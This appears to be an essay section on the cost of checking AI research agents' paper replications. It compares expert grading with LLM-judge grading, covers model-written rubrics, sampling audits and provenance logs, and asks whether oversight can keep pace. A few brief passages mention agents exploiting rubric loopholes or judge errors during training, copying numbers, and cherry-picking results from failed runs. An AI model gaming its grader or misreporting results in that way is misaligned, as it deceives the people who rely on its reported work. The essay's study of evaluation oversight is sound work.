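Each PaperBench rubric and its addendum took many tens of hours of labour over several weeks. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the quality they wanted, so hiring more staff wouldn't easily speed up the work. The work also depends on the papers' authors, and fewer than half of the 42 the team contacted agreed to take part. At $100 an hour, the hypothetical expert rate in the team's cost estimates, a rubric that took 50 hours would cost $5,000, and 20 would cost $100,000.

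Equivalence tests are cheaper to build than rubrics. Xiang and colleagues spent about 12 hours on each of their 36 papers, or 432 hours in total, which is 4.3 hours for each of the 100 tasks. At the same hourly rate, the tests for one paper cost $1,200. They cover only a few functions per paper and need the authors' code, but running them takes no expert time, whereas a rubric still leaves hundreds of requirements to mark.

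Benchmarks can spread the cost of building a rubric over many submissions. If ten agents each attempt a paper three times, a $5,000 rubric adds about $167 to the cost of each attempt. A researcher who wants to check one implementation of one new paper would pay the full $5,000.

The cost of building a rubric can also recur. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, asks researchers to judge three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own published papers. It proposes turning the weaknesses they find into new rubric entries, because better agents fail in new ways. For example, an entry about a missing loss function is little use once every agent writes one and the mistakes are in how the code combines its terms.

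### Applying the standard

Starace and colleagues assume in their cost comparison that an expert takes 12 hours to grade a submission. The last column of the table gives the cost of grading one agent on 20 papers, with three runs per paper.

| Grader | One submission | 60 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 12 hours at $100 an hour | $1,200 | $72,000 |
| o1 judge | $830 | $49,800 |
| o3-mini judge | $66 | $3,960 |
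| o3-mini judge, code requirements only | $10 | $600 |

Twelve hours is probably an underestimate. The average rubric has 416 leaves, so the expert would have less than two minutes for each. At 15 minutes each, the limit the rubrics' writers aimed for, grading an average rubric would take 104 hours and cost $10,400.

Even if grading takes only 12 hours, the expert costs more than the run being graded. A 12-hour run of o1 with IterativeAgent cost about $400 in API credits, which is a third of the expert's fee and six times the cost of the o3-mini judge. At that rate, grading all 646 runs in the original study by hand would have taken 7,752 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person.

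### Model prices since 2025

The o3-mini judge uses about 50 million input tokens and about 2 million output tokens to grade each submission. *Reasoning in High Gear*, a news article on o3-mini's release, lists its price as $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. At those prices, grading a submission costs about $64, close to the reported $66. The table shows the same calculation for other models. Their prices come from two OpenAI sources: *Flagship models*, its price list in late 2026, and *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, which announced price cuts from 30 July 2026.

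| Model | Input and output price per million tokens | One submission |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | $15.00 and $60.00 | $870 |
| o3-mini | $1.10 and $4.40 | $64 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the July cut | $0.20 and $1.20 | $12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 and $5.00 | $60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 and $10.00 | $120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 and $50.00 | $600 |

The cheapest option now costs about a tenth of what o3-mini did, while OpenAI's strongest model costs nearly ten times as much as o3-mini. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI claims that a task costing a dollar on the leading models of a year earlier costs about 6 cents on GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI is describing its own product, and its claim is about tasks in general rather than grading.

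Caching could lower the cost further. The judge rereads the same paper for every leaf, and OpenAI charges 5% to 10% of the normal price for input it has recently stored. If 80% of the input got that discount, grading with GPT-6.1 Terra would cost about $22 instead of $60, ignoring the charge for storing the input.

These estimates all assume that a newer model uses as many tokens as o3-mini did. They also don't show whether a $6 judge is accurate enough. An evaluator could test that by running the judge on PaperBench's human-graded submissions.

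A cheaper judge can preserve the ranking of agents and still get the scores wrong. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on financial spreadsheets, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge to balance accuracy against cost. It reports that Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger and more expensive model, was stricter when it regraded 303 attempts, but the gap between two leading agents changed only from 11.28 to 11.58 points.

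### Grading less of each submission

PaperBench Code-Dev cuts grading costs by about 85%. Starace and colleagues also expect it to halve the agent's run time, which would reduce the cost of producing 20 submissions with o1 from $8,000 to $4,000. However, its scores depend entirely on code requirements, the type of requirement the judge graded least accurately.

Collapsing the rubric also makes grading cheaper. Below a chosen depth, the evaluator merges all the requirements in a branch into one entry, and the judge scores that entry between 0 and 1 instead of marking each leaf. In a preliminary trial on one submission, cutting the rubric at the third level made grading ten times cheaper, and the total score stayed close to the full rubric's. Starace and colleagues also saw cases where the method worked badly.

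A similar total doesn't show that the collapsed rubric works, because the judge could score one branch too high and another too low. Collapsing the rubric also removes the scores for individual leaves, so a reader can no longer look up whether a submission contains the paper's loss function. The method could become more useful as judges improve, since experts wouldn't need to break a component into 50 small requirements if a judge could reliably assess it as a whole. That would make rubrics cheaper to build as well as to apply.

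### Rubrics written by models

In 2025, Starace and colleagues found models such as o1 excellent at understanding and summarising papers but unable to write a reliable rubric from start to finish. A model's draft was also hard to review because the rubrics are so complex. Later studies of automatic rubrics mostly come from other fields, and their results vary widely.

*RubricBench* (2026) compares model-written rubrics with human ones. It found that the best method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started from high-level criteria that people had chosen. Models also wrote more unnecessary rules, at 17.9% of their criteria compared with 10.1% for people. In one example, a good answer had to recognise that the request wasn't feasible. The human rubric required this, but the model's rubric checked for details such as specific software libraries. A rubric for a machine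 learning paper could go wrong in the same way if it rewarded using a standard optimiser but didn't check for the new loss.

Generated rubrics did much better in *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, where they covered 90.9% of 242 criteria validated by the software's maintainers. The maintainers' rubrics covered only 59.8% of the 361 generated criteria. Some of the unmatched generated criteria may be unnecessary, but experts who later read the generated rubrics often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of themselves. The generating agents worked from research into each task and from writing principles that experts had reviewed, which may explain part of the difference from *RubricBench*. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in what counts as a match.

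*FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates rubrics for financial research with guidance from experts, found that competing methods named most of the experts' criteria but left out the specific values. For the FRE paper, this would mean an entry like "the encoder discretises the reward" that doesn't specify 32 bins, so code with 16 bins would pass. *FinAutoRubric* included the experts' values more often than the other methods did. Scores from its rubrics tracked scores from expert rubrics at least as closely as the best alternative's did, though the difference was within the noise.

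Having people correct a model's draft is a compromise, but it may save less work than it seems to. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, had two models draft its rubrics, and six experts still spent about 150 hours revising them. Reviewers may also anchor on the draft, accepting how it frames the task and overlooking what it omits. To avoid this, *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had people both write and review all 2,593 of its criteria.

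Some systems skip the human check. *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025) extracts hundreds of yes-or-no criteria from a paper and uses them to find and fix errors in generated code. This is a sensible way to help an agent keep track of details, but it would be weaker as an independent test because the same misreading can affect both the criteria and the code. For example, a model that wrongly divides by $\beta$ in the DPO loss may also write a criterion that requires the division, so the function passes.

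### How much experts agree

PaperBench's test of its judges treats the human grades as correct, so it can't show how often a second expert would have marked a leaf differently. Work on related tasks suggests that experts agree well on narrow factual questions and less well on how important something is.

Ma and colleagues had annotators decide independently whether a method's description was complete enough to implement. The annotators agreed on 92% of the real cases (kappa 0.84) and 96% of the synthetic ones (kappa 0.92). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess individual criticisms from reviews of published papers. Two scientists judged each of 908 criticisms. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a criticism was correct and whether it had enough evidence, but only moderately on how significant it was.

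A rubric involves both narrow factual judgements and judgements about significance. Two experts will usually agree on whether the code uses 32 bins, but they are more likely to disagree on how much weight the binning deserves relative to the loss. Paying a second expert to regrade every leaf of the rubric may therefore be less useful than paying them to set the weights independently.

Such studies themselves take a lot of expert time. The scientists in the review study spent 469 hours on 109 sets of assessments, or 4.3 hours per set. *ReplicationBench* asked ten paper authors to rate three agents' work on one paper each, and chose the paper on which the agents had scored highest. This was a reasonable way to limit the authors' workload, but the ratings probably make the agents look better than they are.

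### Auditing a sample of the judge's marks

An expert can check a random sample of the judge's marks. With three runs on each of PaperBench's 20 papers, the judge gives about 25,000 marks. Suppose an expert rechecks 200 of them, spends 15 minutes on each, and agrees with 90%. At $100 an hour, the audit takes 50 hours and costs $5,000. The judge's true agreement rate with the expert is then probably between 86% and 94%.

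The sample gives a precise enough estimate to decide whether to trust the average score, but it covers less than 1% of the marks, so it would almost certainly miss a wrong pass on one particular loss function. It is also less informative if the marks come from only a few submissions, because a single misreading of a repository may make many of the judge's marks on it wrong. In *MBABench-2.0*, experts checked 1,152 of the judge's decisions, but these came from only 12 attempts.

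For faithfulness, it makes more sense to choose the leaves by importance. If three leaves per paper contain the core of its method, an expert could check them in all 60 submissions, a total of 180 leaves, in 45 hours for $4,500. Adding the o3-mini judge would bring the total to $8,460, about 12% of the cost of full expert grading. The estimate of 15 minutes per leaf assumes that the expert already knows the paper, so 20 unfamiliar papers would add many hours of reading. Somebody also has to identify the core leaves correctly, which is again a judgement about significance.

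### Logs, seeds and provenance

Evaluators can also reduce the expert's work by requiring agents to submit random seeds, logs and a record of which run produced each number. Without these, an expert may have to rerun an experiment to find out where a number came from.

Few systems supply them voluntarily. The August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 research systems.

| Released or disclosed | Systems |
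|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |

A system counts in the last row if it releases either seeds or traces, so at most nine release both. Of the 19 systems for AI and machine learning research, eight release at least one. A second person recoded ten of the systems using only their abstracts and agreed with 90% of the labels for released material. The survey didn't test whether the released code runs, so the 83% figure measures only availability.

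Requiring these records adds little work, because the software around an agent can save them automatically. They help most against copied numbers and results picked from many failed attempts. Like the evidence records in Paper-replication, they don't show whether an equation is right, so they can't replace reading the code.

### Can checking keep pace?

An agent doing back-to-back 12-hour runs produces 730 submissions a year. If each took 12 hours to grade, grading them all would take 8,760 hours, the work of about five full-time experts. Running more agents in parallel requires only money, but new experts take years to train.

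The strongest argument for delegating grading to AI judges is that their capacity grows as the agents' does. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhuge and colleagues in which judges that work as agents agreed with human experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for simple prompts, and cut the work from 86 hours to 2. A judge that catches most mistakes is also better than no check at all, which is often the alternative. Its scores may be good enough for purposes other than certification. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which trains models to write research plans, accepts imperfect scores from its grader as long as they steer training toward better plans.

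More capable judges cost more. *AJ-Bench* (2026) found that letting judges act in the environment they were assessing improved their performance on most types of task, but it tested additional judge models on only a subset because of the expense. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, compares five such judges on three benchmarks and finds uneven gains.

When a model replaces expert graders, its errors are hard to detect without those experts, and a second model is a poor substitute for them. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), scores from a GPT-5.6 Sol judge and a Claude Opus 5.5 judge had a rank correlation of 0.91 over 306 runs, but both could give a high score to the same wrong analysis. The study used separate stress tests with altered data to see how much the judges' scores changed in response. Its judge also saw only the first 1,200 characters of each message or tool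 output, and only the beginning and end of a long run. Shortening the input saves money, but the judge cannot detect errors in the text that was removed.

If developers train agents on a judge's scores, an error rate measured on ordinary submissions may underestimate the judge's errors on those agents' work, because training rewards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out loopholes in their rubrics.

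Experts can therefore reasonably delegate most of the marking, provided that they keep checking the core leaves, the requirements that define the method. At three core leaves per submission, checking the agent's 730 submissions a year would take about 550 hours of expert time, roughly a third of a full-time job. This works only if the papers already have rubrics. If each submission were for a different paper and each rubric took 50 hours to write, the rubrics would take 36,500 hours, or about 20 people working full-time for a year. For new papers, writing rubrics limits verification more than applying them does, and cheaper judges don't remove that limit.
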